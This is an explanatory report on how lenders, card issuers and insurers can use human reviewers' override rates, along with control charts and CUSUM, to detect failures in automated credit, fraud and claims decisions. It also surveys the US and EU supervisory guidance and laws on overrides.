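# Using human reviewers' verdicts to detect failures in automated credit, fraud and claims decisions

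## How credit, fraud and claims decisions are automated, and where people review them

Lenders, card issuers and insurers use software to make many of their routine decisions. An automated decision system takes in details of a loan application, payment or claim and either makes a decision or recommends one to a person who decides. Some of these systems are statistical models fitted to past cases, and others are lists of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats both as automated decision-making. Including both is sensible for catching failures, because a wrong rule can refuse as many people as a bad model.

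Firms usually leave some cases to people. A reviewer is anyone who looks at a case the system has scored or decided and can change the result: an underwriter at a lender, a fraud analyst at a card issuer, a claims examiner or clinician at an insurer. The reviewer's recorded decision is the verdict. A verdict that reverses or changes the system's result is an override, and any other verdict is an agreement. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases that end in an override. Cases that no person looks at, which the trade calls straight-through decisions, have no verdict.

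### A loan application

When someone applies online for a personal loan, the lender's software pulls a credit report and passes it, with the application form, to a scorecard, a model that gives points for characteristics such as income or past missed payments and adds them into a score. A higher score usually means a lower risk of default. Most high-street lenders rely mainly on such models to judge new customers, according to Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for small and medium-sized UK lenders. The software then compares the score with a cut-off. It approves applicants above the cut-off, unless one of the lender's policy rules blocks them, and declines those below.

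Some lenders have a person review marginal applications. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the federal regulator of US national banks, gives the example of banks that send every application scoring between 190 and 210 to an analyst. The analyst might read the score, the application form and the credit report, perhaps ask for payslips, then approve or decline the application and record a reason. The OCC divides overrides of the score into three kinds. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. An informational override is based on information the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override is based on "gut feeling".

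In credit, a low-side override approves an applicant whom the system would reject, and a high-side override rejects one whom it would approve. The applicant at 204 fits neither definition neatly, because the system referred the case instead of deciding it. Banks commonly left the whole referral band out of their override counts. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off, which makes an approval at 204 a low-side override.

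Two lenders can report very different override rates for the same behaviour, depending on how they calculate them. For example, a lender might receive 10,000 applications, of which 6,000 score above 210, 1,000 fall in the band and 3,000 score below 190. Underwriters approve 400 of those in the band and 60 of those below it. If the lender ignores the band, its low-side override rate is 60 out of 3,000, or 2%. The OCC's method includes the band, so the rate is 460 out of 4,000, or 11.5%. The OCC also divides by every applicant on that side of the cut-off, including those no underwriter saw, while the override rate defined above divides by reviewed cases only.

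In a set-up like this, most applications outside the referral band are decided without human review. Fair4All Finance gives the example of a made-up lender that sorts applicants into ten score bands. The software declines everyone in the lowest band. In the middle bands, where the human verdicts come from, acceptance rises with the score as people override more of the referred cases. At the top, only policy rules stop an approval.

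### A card payment

When a customer pays by card, the request goes to the bank that issued the card, and the bank's software has to answer almost at once, which leaves no time for a person to review the payment first. A fraud model scores the payment on features such as the amount, the merchant, the location and the customer's recent spending. Here a high score means suspicion. The software also applies fixed rules, which might, for example, block a third online purchase within a minute from an unfamiliar device. Most payments score low and go through. The software declines the most suspicious ones immediately, and some of the rest raise an alert.

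Alerts go into a queue for a fraud analyst. Many banks first send the customer an automatic text message asking about the transaction, and a reply can close the alert before an analyst opens it. Otherwise, the analyst sees the score, the rules that fired and the account's recent transactions, and may phone the customer. The verdict is usually "fraud", which agrees with the system, or "genuine", which overrides it. The bank blocks the card or keeps it blocked if the verdict is "fraud", and lifts any restriction if it is "genuine".

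Fraud review differs from the loan case in two ways. The analyst can clear a false alarm but ordinarily can't stop a payment the system wrongly let through, because a payment that raised no alert never enters the queue. The analyst's verdict also often comes after the system's decision has taken effect. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists several points where a firm can place human review, including approval before action and review by exception. The underwriter at 204 gives approval before action, while the fraud analyst mostly reviews by exception.

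### An insurance claim

When a hospital bills a health insurer for a scan, the insurer's software checks that the policy was in force, that it covers the procedure, that the billing codes are consistent with each other and that the bill is not a duplicate. Many of these checks are plain rules, but insurers are adding models. Humphreys (2025) discusses a survey of 93 health insurers in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo to fellow US insurance regulators. The memo mentions models that suspend claims, recommend approvals, resolve failed checks and select which claims go to manual examiners.

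If a claim passes the automated checks, the insurer can pay it without anyone reading it. If the claim fails a check or a model flags it, an examiner sees the bill, the policy terms, the reason for the flag and any medical records the insurer has requested. Questions of medical need go to a nurse or doctor. The verdict is to pay the claim in full, pay part of it or deny it.

Insurers are much more willing to let software approve requests than deny them. The clearest numbers concern prior authorization, the approval that some treatments need in advance. Among companies selling individual policies, Humphreys counted 52 that were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 9 for denial. Limiting automated denials is a reasonable way to protect patients, but it means that reviewers mostly see requests the software did not approve. If the software began to approve too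 many, reviewers would therefore record few verdicts against it.

### How the systems fail

All of these systems make mistakes even when they are working normally, and the firm accepted some level of error when it put them into service. An incident is a period when a system makes materially more errors, or worse ones, than the firm accepted, whatever the cause.

A broken data feed causes abrupt failures. If a credit bureau changes its file format, for example, the field for missed payments may arrive blank. The scorecard then reads the blank as a clean record, and scores jump overnight. One of Fair4All Finance's worked examples charts one characteristic that holds steady for months and then shifts sharply in the last three monthly readings. The cause could be a data fault or a deliberate change in lending policy, and it can't be determined from the chart alone. A faulty software release looks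 similar. If the new version drops a rule or reads the wrong cut-off, the errors begin as soon as it is released.

A rule may be wrong from the start. If the person who wrote an insurer's rules left a covered procedure off the list, the software refuses every claim for it from the first day, so the data contain no shift that would reveal the error.

Changes in the population are slower and come in several forms. In the OCC's example, the number of good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200 falls from 60 to 30 after the market shifts, which roughly doubles the bad share from 1.6% to 3.2%. The scorecard still ranks applicants correctly and still passes the usual test of validity. In a worse version, the odds also flatten across the score range, so a high score no longer separates good applicants from bad as well as it did. The OCC also describes mail campaigns in which losses far exceeded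 the forecast because too many weak applicants and too few strong ones responded, even though borrowers at each score behaved almost exactly as the model projected. An underwriter reading those files one at a time would have found little wrong with any score.

New fraud patterns differ from all of these because fraudsters actively look for schemes the model misses. A model trained on last year's stolen-card purchases can give a low score to a scheme absent from its training data. Low scores raise no alerts, so analysts may not see the new scheme until customers complain.

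The EDPS warns against assuming that an automated system will pass doubtful cases to a person. The system may not detect that it is operating outside the conditions its designers had in mind, and even one that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless it was designed to hand cases over.

### Why verdicts are attractive as a signal

The obvious way to find out whether a system has gone wrong is to wait for outcomes such as defaults, chargebacks (payments that the bank reverses after a customer disputes them) or successful appeals. The OCC wrote in 1997 that the creditworthiness of accepted applicants normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. Fair4All Finance gives 12 to 18 months as the usual window for an application scorecard, so lenders' newest full results describe decisions that are at least a year old. By the OCC's estimate, developing and validating a new model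 may take another 12 to 24 months. A bank that waited the full 18 to 24 months for defaults could therefore take two and a half to four years from the first bad approval to replace the model.

Lenders can shorten the wait by using a weaker measure. Fair4All Finance suggests counting accounts that fall two payments behind within six months, as a proxy for default within twelve months.

Outcomes in fraud and claims are known sooner, but they can still take months. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days to dispute a fraudulent payment, so losses from one week's fraud can keep appearing for about four months. Under US federal rules, a member of an employer health plan has at least 180 days to appeal a denied claim, and the plan then has up to 60 days to decide an appeal over care the patient has already received, so a slow case can take about eight months.

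Some decisions never produce an outcome. A refused loan cannot default and a blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback, so the loss figures will not show if the system has started refusing good customers.

One fast alternative, which needs no outcomes, is to monitor the scores themselves. The standard measure is the Population Stability Index. The lender divides the scores into bands, finds each band's share of recent applicants (o) and of the data used to build the model (d), and adds up (o − d) × ln(o/d) across the bands. A band that doubles from 10% to 20% of applicants contributes 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. By convention, a total of 0.10 is a moderate shift and 0.25 a severe one. The index measures change rather than error, so, as Fair4All Finance points out, a growing new product can raise it while the model still works well.

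Reviewers can give a verdict quickly. A fraud analyst may close an alert within hours, and an underwriter may settle a referred loan in a day or two. The verdict is also an opinion on whether that particular decision was right, from someone who may have information that the model lacks. It costs almost nothing extra, because the firm already pays for the review and records the result. However, reviewers may rely too much on the system's own answer, a tendency known as automation bias.

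### How much of the work people still see

Recent surveys suggest that people are still involved in much of this work, but most of the surveys do not count cases. In the UK, 196 firms answered an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of those that completed the full version had deployed AI agents, meaning software that can carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. These figures are little guide to the use of ordinary scorecards, which have approved and declined loans for decades but are not called agents.

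The US insurance figures have a similar gap. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* is the full report on the survey that Humphreys summarised, published by the NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association. In it, 54 of 84 insurers said that none of their AI algorithms ran without human intervention, and another 27 put the share at 5% or less. But these figures count algorithms, not claims, and a single algorithm can pay a very large number of claims. They also exclude generalized linear models, an older, common type of statistical model.

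The best recent figures on the share of claims decisions insurers automate come from Adacta, which sells insurance software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *State of Claims Process Automation 2026*, a survey of 110 European insurers, found that just over half fully automate 10% or less of their claims decisions, and only 8% automate more than half.

The share of decisions that people review will probably shrink, by more for some kinds of decision than for others. Freshfields (2026), another law firm writing on the Mills Review, describes a likely model in which firms automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and keep stronger human controls for high-value actions. Reviewers' verdicts would then come from fewer and less typical cases. The question is whether a change in those verdicts can still show that a system has begun to fail, and how much sooner than defaults,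 chargebacks and appeals would.

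## What bank supervisors and laws say about overrides

For almost thirty years, US bank supervisors have told banks to track overrides, because an override may reveal something the model has missed or show a loan officer ignoring a model that works. A high override rate is consistent with either explanation, and official texts have emphasized first one and then the other. Since April 2026, the main US guidance has contained no mention of overrides.

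### Early guidance on credit scoring

The OCC's 1997 bulletin, written after its examiners found banks misusing credit scores, listed excessive overrides among the problems. The OCC's main concern was that a bank that overrides its scorecard too often loses the benefit of having one. It told banks to set a maximum override rate, track every override by reason, measure how the overridden loans performed and phase out any overrides that had not proved effective. It set no maximum itself, because the right level depends on the product and on how heavily the bank relies on the score. It also accepted that overrides might rise after a bank switches from human underwriting to a scorecard, until staff gain confidence in the new system.

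The same bulletin includes an early version of the idea that overrides can expose a faulty model. The OCC wanted banks to monitor override levels partly to find out whether the model lacked a factor that affects borrowers' behavior. For example, if underwriters keep approving applicants with low scores and large deposits, and those borrowers repay, the bank has a reason to add deposits to the scorecard.

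The OCC divided monitoring reports into two groups. Front-end reports compare current applicants with the population used to develop the model. They are available soon after a model goes into service, and the OCC described them as a possible early warning. Back-end reports measure the quality of the loans, so a bank can't produce them until accounts have aged. The OCC put override tracking in this second group, with delinquencies, and did not present it as an early warning. That makes sense if the aim is to learn whether overridden loans default. But a bank can count overrides by reason without waiting for accounts to age, and one with enough applications could do so every month.

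The OCC also used overrides to look for discrimination. Its examiners might compare applicants whom a bank had approved by override with applicants from a legally protected group who had similar scores but were refused. If the refused applicants were just as well qualified, the overrides would be evidence of a problem with the underwriters, even if the scorecard was sound.

Some trade advice from the period blamed staff even more firmly. Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999), a column for bank compliance staff, suggested an audit once overrides reached 5%, or even less, with particular attention to individual branches and loan officers. If a disproportionate number of bad loans were ones the system had rejected, the column concluded that the system was working and the loan officer was at fault.

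A 5% trigger is hard to apply unless the bank also specifies how it calculates the rate. The lender in the earlier example approved 460 applicants who scored below 210. Its low-side rate is 11.5% by the OCC's method and 2% if the lender leaves out the referral band. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller US banks, also has an overall rate that divides all overrides by all applicants. That rate is 4.6% for this lender, assuming it made no high-side overrides. Only the 11.5% rate would trigger the audit.

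The March 2007 chapter *Scoring and Modeling* in the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* treats a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off score. It also says that overrides make it harder to measure whether the scorecard is working, because the scorecard alone no longer determines which loans are on the books. Examiners are to check the number and type of overrides, whether managers read the override reports, and whether overrides have affected loan quality.

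The FDIC manual is unusual in listing extremely low volumes of exceptions as a possible warning sign, alongside high or rising volumes. Exceptions are approved loans that break the bank's lending policy or underwriting guidelines, a category that overlaps with low-side overrides. The FDIC says a lack of exceptions may mean the bank's policy is too vague for anyone to break. Exceptions could also be rare because reviewers have stopped disagreeing with the system, although the manual does not discuss this.

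### The 2011 guidance

The *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the OCC, contains the clearest official statement that overrides point to a flawed model. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, and it applied to models of all kinds, from credit scores to measures of trading risk. The FDIC adopted the text in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes the full passage on overrides.

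The agencies observed that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. They took such overrides as evidence that the model has limits or is in some way not working as intended. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's performance, was often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

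The second test is more informative than the first. If the 460 applicants approved below the cut-off default no more often than applicants who scored just above it, the underwriters have picked out good borrowers whom the scorecard would have refused, probably by using information it doesn't include. But a lender can run this test only on approved applicants and has to wait to see who defaults, so the test is as slow as the outcome data that reviewers' verdicts are supposed to improve on.

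The 2011 statement is also weaker evidence that overrides can serve as an alarm than it may seem. Every model has limitations, and reviewers may make the same overrides at the same rate for years, without any incident, because a scorecard has never included deposits. The agencies discussed the level of overrides but not whether a sudden change in the rate could show that a working model had begun to fail. They based their advice on supervisory and industry experience, gave no figure for a high rate, and cited no study of how often overrides had exposed a bad model.

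In the same text, the agencies also gave a reason to be wary of relying on a model's users to find its faults. Users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and they tend to focus on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. For example, a lending team with a sales target will probably object to wrongful rejections sooner than to wrongful approvals. Under both the original and the FDIC version, banks should therefore seek criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model.

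### The April 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks, rescinds the OCC's copy of the 2011 guidance. It also rescinds the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including the appendix on overrides.

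The new text runs to twelve pages and does not mention overrides, though some of its general advice could cover them. Banks are to monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change, and feedback from users can provide "business insights that enhance future development". The new text omits the earlier warning that users seldom challenge results that favour them and the recommendation to review each model at least once a year. The agencies' announcements give no specific reason for dropping the override passage. They describe the revision as a move towards broad principles that each bank can adapt to its own risks. A bank that already analyses its overrides is free to continue.

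The revised guidance also covers fewer systems. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, agentic AI and deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Because of the last exclusion, a badly written fraud rule that blocks thousands of genuine payments may not count as a model under the guidance, even though a statistical fraud score running beside it would. The Federal Reserve adds that a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

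The guidance states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. An OCC rule already stops examiners from issuing formal criticisms over non-compliance with any supervisory guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Under a footnote in the new text, the agencies can still act over violations of law, or over unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. However, examiners no longer have a current interagency text that tells banks to analyse overrides.

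The FDIC's credit card manual appears to still be in use. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) lists only two documents that the agency withdrew: its letter adopting the 2011 guidance and a 2021 letter on models used against money laundering. If the manual is still in use, the FDIC has, somewhat oddly, withdrawn the text that treated overrides as evidence against the model and kept the one that is more concerned with overrides as a threat to it.

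The OCC has since addressed part of the gap left by the exclusion of newer AI. In November 2026 it issued a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", which it uses to include ordinary generative and agentic AI. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection. It lists human controls and performance monitoring as separate components (OCC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the considerations for banks include human approval of consequential decisions and continuous monitoring, but the framework creates no new requirements. A commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), describes the language as largely permissive, with frequent use of "may" and "could".

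*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports, based on unnamed sources, that US regulators are asking banks how they monitor and approve the actions of AI agents and whether people remain involved in key decisions. A bank could answer yes to the last question without ever having checked how often those people disagree with the system.

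### Laws that require a reviewer

Most of the relevant laws require a person to review decisions but don't require the firm to study that person's verdicts.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where a firm makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers lenders that use automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness. Their applicants can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision.

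These rights should produce more verdicts, but only on cases where the applicant asks for review. Requests will come mainly from people refused a loan, since those wrongly approved usually have no reason to ask. Requests for review are therefore unlikely to reveal that a scorecard has begun approving too many weak applicants. Some US states require a clinician to take part in denials of medical claims, which also produces verdicts mainly on wrongful denials.

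The EU's AI Act sets conditions for human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a lender to have someone review every application.

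The Act treats credit, fraud and claims decisions differently. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an explicit exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Its high-risk list also includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, but not claims handling. So of the loan application, the card payment and the hospital bill described earlier, only the loan application clearly falls into a high-risk category. Software that runs solely on rules written by people is generally outside the Act's definition of AI, which leaves a gap much like the one in the new US guidance.

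As adopted in 2024, the Act set these high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whichever date binds a lender, regulators have had little time to show how they will apply the articles on oversight.

### Rules that require someone to analyse the verdicts

The strongest requirement to analyse overrides is in the EU's bank capital rules. Banks with supervisory permission can use their own models to rate borrowers, and those ratings help determine how much capital the banks must hold. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating, record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform, including for each person responsible. A bank that does this should be able to tell whether a cluster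 of overrides came from one officer or from many who had noticed the same problem.

Under European Banking Authority guidelines, banks should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each rating model, act if staff exceed it, and compare how well the model predicts risk with and without the overrides. The guidelines also recognise that many overrides may mean the model leaves out an important driver of risk. US agencies removed essentially the same idea from their guidance in 2026, but in Europe it remains attached to a binding regulation.

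However, the rule covers only a small part of the decisions in this report. It concerns ratings used for capital, so it does not apply to card fraud alerts, insurance claims or lenders that use standard regulatory formulas instead of their own models. It may also miss some overrides at the banks it covers. An underwriter who approves the applicant at 204 and leaves the risk grade unchanged has overridden the lending system but not the rating, so the bank has to analyse that override only if its own policy or another rule requires it.

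The AI Act requires monitoring but does not specify that reviewers' verdicts should be part of it. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about relevant problems. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Verdicts would be an obvious source of data for both duties, and a provider could ask for them in its instructions. The Act treats a bank as meeting the deployer's monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law, which again leaves the details largely to banking supervisors.

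The duty to report serious incidents is even less likely to prompt a study of overrides. Serious incidents under the AI Act include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A scorecard that began rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity could qualify, but one that approved too many people who later defaulted ordinarily would not, although this report would count it as an incident. The general deadline for a report is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, so the duty applies only once someone has noticed a problem.

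Insurance supervisors have so far relied on general expectations. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half of US states have since issued their own versions. Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written programme for governing AI throughout their business, including claims and fraud detection. Its controls should reflect the possible harm to consumers and how much people take part in the final decision. Insurers should also test models in use and check for drift, a decline in performance as conditions change.

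In August 2025, the European insurance supervisor EIOPA published an opinion on AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, including those used in claims handling. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems. EIOPA expects insurers to arrange human oversight and to keep the systems accurate over their whole life, in proportion to the risk, but lets them choose the measures.

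The NAIC bulletin comes closest to using reviewers to test the system, because it lists comparison with expert review as one way to validate a model. An insurer could do this by having examiners decide a sample of claims and counting how often the model agreed. The bulletin does not specify whether examiners should see the model's answer first, which may raise the agreement rate without improving the model.

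## What an override rate measures and how a change in it is detected

The override rate counts justified and mistaken overrides together, so a rate of 5% could come from careful reviewers checking a good system or from careless reviewers checking a bad system.

### The override-rate formula

The rate depends on three quantities. The error rate, e, is the share of reviewed cases that the system gets wrong. The catch rate, s, is the probability that a reviewer overrides the system when it is wrong. The false override rate, f, is the probability that a reviewer overrides it when it is right. The override rate, r, is then:

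r = e × s + (1 − e) × f

"Wrong" is easy to define for a duplicate bill but harder for a loan, because a sound borrower can lose a job and default. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, points out that when a borrower defaults after a reviewer's upgrade, the cause may be bad luck rather than a mistake by the reviewer. The formula for loans therefore has to describe averages over many cases.

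Suppose examiners at a health insurer review 500 automated claims decisions a day. The system is wrong on 4% of them, and the examiners override 60% of its wrong decisions and 3% of its correct ones. On an average day, they override 12 of the 20 wrong decisions and about 14 of the 480 correct ones. The override rate is 5.28%, and more than half of the overrides mistakenly reverse correct decisions.

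If the system's errors double to 8%, the examiners catch 24 errors a day and still make about 14 false overrides. The override rate rises to 7.56%. That is an increase of 2.28 percentage points, although the error rate went up by 4 points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

r = f + e × (s − f)

If s and f stay fixed, the override rate changes by (s − f) times the change in the error rate, and here s − f is 0.57. A reviewer who overrides one case in ten at random overrides 10% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones, so s and f are both 0.10. That reviewer's override rate is 10% whether the system is always right or always wrong, so it carries no information about the system.

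Most real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these examples. A weaker team might catch only 15% of errors and overrule 1% of correct results. If the system's errors double, that team's override rate rises only from 1.56% to 2.12%, which is about three extra overrides a day on 500 daily claims.

Errors can also rise without changing the override rate. If errors double to 8% while the first team's catch rate falls from 0.60 to 0.315, the override rate stays at 5.28%, but the number of wrong results the examiners miss rises from 8 a day to about 27.

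An incident that produces unfamiliar errors can leave the override rate flat even if the reviewers work exactly as they did before. Suppose they still catch 60% of the familiar errors but only 3% of the new ones, because the new errors look so much like correct results. If the two kinds are equally common, the average catch rate falls to 31.5%, which can offset the increase in errors. The catch rate can also fall for other reasons, including automation bias.

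### What else moves the rate

When a system is usually right, the override rate is most sensitive to how often reviewers override its correct results. In the first team's case, the override rate rises by 0.96 percentage points for each point added to the false override rate, but by only 0.04 for each point added to the catch rate. A rise in the false override rate from 3% to about 5.4% would lift the override rate to 7.56%, as would a doubling of the system's errors.

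FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* notes that a rising number of overrides can indicate reduced confidence in the model and may warrant redeveloping it. It also suggests checking whether the underwriter understands how scores work. Both possibilities deserve equal attention, because a modest change in underwriters' habits can affect the override rate as much as a serious change in the model.

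*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes comparing override rates across categories of work, and treats a high rate in one category as a sign of systematic misalignment between the AI and expert judgment. This is nearly true by definition, since an override is a disagreement. The paper also suggests that such patterns identify where AI-assisted decisions go wrong, but a lender could conclude that only if it knew its experts were right. Experts who override 60% of wrong results and 20% of correct ones will override about 22% of cases in a category where the system is wrong only 4% of the time.

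*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists override frequency among the signals that fraud and credit teams can use while they wait for outcomes. Solozobov warns that these signals are noisy, arrive days to weeks after the underlying change, and can't distinguish a failing model from a new policy, a seasonal pattern or a change in staffing.

Still, overrides may reveal changes that faster measures miss. Solozobov tested monitors of a model's inputs, scores and confidence on about 590,000 card transactions. The monitors detected every simulated change in the inputs, but missed changes in how likely the same kinds of transaction were to be fraudulent. Solozobov rates overrides and similar signals as moderately able to detect such changes, but this is his own judgement, as the experiments didn't include overrides.

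### Control charts

Override counts vary by chance, so a firm needs a rule for when a rise is too large to ignore. The standard tool is a control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. For a proportion, such as an override rate, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the limits as:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the usual rate and n is the number of cases in each sample. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies by chance from one sample to the next. Statisticians write it as sigma, so these are three-sigma limits.

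The first team reviews 500 claims a day and usually overrides 5.28% of them, or about 26. The standard deviation of the daily override rate is almost exactly one percentage point, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the usual rate, is 8.28%, or 41.4 overrides. At least 42 overrides in a day would therefore trigger an alarm.

When the system's errors double, the team averages about 38 overrides a day, which is still below the limit. Because the count varies from day to day, it has about a 27% chance of crossing the limit on any given day, under the normal approximation (which treats daily rates as following a bell curve). The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1/0.27, or about 4 days.

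The weaker team usually makes 7.8 overrides a day, and its alarm limit is 16.1. After the system's errors double, the team averages 10.6 overrides a day, which gives a 4.3% chance of an alarm each day and an average wait of 23 days. In about one such incident in ten, the wait would exceed 52 days. The system now makes 40 errors a day and the team accepts 34 of them, so it accepts nearly 800 wrong results over an average wait.

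These averages are still much shorter than the months or years that defaults and chargebacks can take to appear. Severe failures are detected much sooner. If a blank data field made the system wrong on half of all reviewed claims, even the weaker team would make about 40 overrides a day, and the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first full day.

The normal approximation is less reliable for false alarms. It predicts that a three-sigma upper limit will raise one about every 740 days, but small counts are skewed, so unusually high days are more common than the approximation assumes. An exact calculation gives a false alarm about every 420 days for the first team and every 370 for the weaker one. It also raises the estimate of the weaker team's average detection time slightly, from 23 days to about 25.

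The firm must also choose the period that defines the usual rate. The textbook chapter *MLOps and Production Deployment for Credit Models* describes the trade-off for monitors of credit scores. A fixed reference period produces more false alarms as conditions change, while a rolling one, such as the past six months, can hide slow drift. The same trade-off applies to overrides, and neither kind of period reveals a rule that was wrong from the first day.

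### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

An ordinary control chart tests each day separately. If the weaker team makes 12 overrides on each of eight consecutive days, no single day reaches the limit, though the run would be very unusual for a team that averages 7.8 a day. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the daily excesses over the average. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954.

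A one-sided CUSUM for the weaker team works as follows:

1. Set an allowance, k, slightly above the usual count. A common choice is half a standard deviation, which puts the reference level at about 9.2 overrides a day.
2. Each day, add the number of overrides to the running total and subtract 9.2.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long quiet period can't offset a later rise.
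4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, h. With h at 4.77 standard deviations, the threshold is about 13.2.

Suppose the system's errors double, and over the next eight days the team makes 11, 8, 12, 10, 13, 9, 14 and 12 overrides. Subtracting 9.2 from each day's count and adding up the results gives running totals of 1.8, 0.6, 3.4, 4.2, 8.0, 7.8, 12.6 and 15.4. The running total triggers an alarm on the eighth day. The ordinary chart does not, because it needs a daily count of 17 and the highest is 14.

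Choosing k and h involves a compromise. The statistical software company SAS describes setting them so that the average time to an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short after a shift of the size that matters. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from the software company SigmaXL, an ordinary chart with three-sigma limits on both sides gives a false alarm every 370 observations on average, as does a two-sided CUSUM with k at 0.5 and h at 4.77. The intervals vary widely, and in half of SigmaXL's simulated CUSUM runs the first false alarm came within about 255 observations.

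The table compares a three-sigma upper limit with a one-sided CUSUM at these settings. Under the normal approximation, each raises a false alarm about once in 740 days. The CUSUM figures come from a standard formula for average detection times.

| Team and change in error rate | Override rate | Average wait, daily chart | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team, 4% to 8% | 5.28% to 7.56% | 4 days | 3 days |
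| Weaker team, 4% to 8% | 1.56% to 2.12% | 23 days | 9 days |
| First team, 4% to 5% | 5.28% to 5.85% | 97 days | 26 days |
| Weaker team, 4% to 5% | 1.56% to 1.70% | 237 days | about 100 days |

CUSUM shortens the time to detection considerably when reviewers are weak or the change is small, but only a little when the change is large. Pooling verdicts by the week is simpler but helps the weaker team less. A weekly three-sigma chart would take about 19 working days on average to detect a doubling of errors.

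Firms can also update the total after every case. The surgical study *Sentinel lymph node biopsy for breast cancer using methylene blue dye* did this with an acceptable failure rate of 15% and an unacceptable rate of 30%. Each failure added 0.781 to the total and each success subtracted 0.219. For the first team, with rates of 5.28% and 7.56%, the same formulas would give an increase of about 0.94 for each override and a decrease of about 0.06 for each agreement. An alarm could then come midday, which might matter to a card issuer during a fraud attack.

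There is little direct evidence on how CUSUM performs with reviewers' verdicts. In the closest recent proposal, from medicine, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) suggests applying CUSUM to how often clinicians disagree with an AI model that grades other AI systems' work. The paper proposes using audited cases, including a random sample, and reviewing the system, the grading model and the mix of cases after an alarm, but it doesn't test the idea on data.

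### False alarms from many charts

A single chart for all claims can miss a failure that affects only one product, so firms often want separate charts for each product, region or type of decision. But each extra chart increases the chance of a false alarm. *MLOps and Production Deployment for Credit Models* gives the example of a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate, which produces 3.65 false alarms a year. A bank with 50 such monitors would get one every other day.

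The chapter lists three standard fixes. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of monitors. Each of the 50 monitors then has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm each day. Detection would be slower: for a monitor with the first team's volume and override rates, the average wait for an alarm after errors double would rise from about 2 days to 7.

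The second fix limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The third is a sequential test, similar to CUSUM, with an expected rate of one false alarm per monitor per quarter. That rate is too high for a large bank, because 50 monitors would produce about 200 false alarms a year, slightly more than the number the fixes were meant to reduce.

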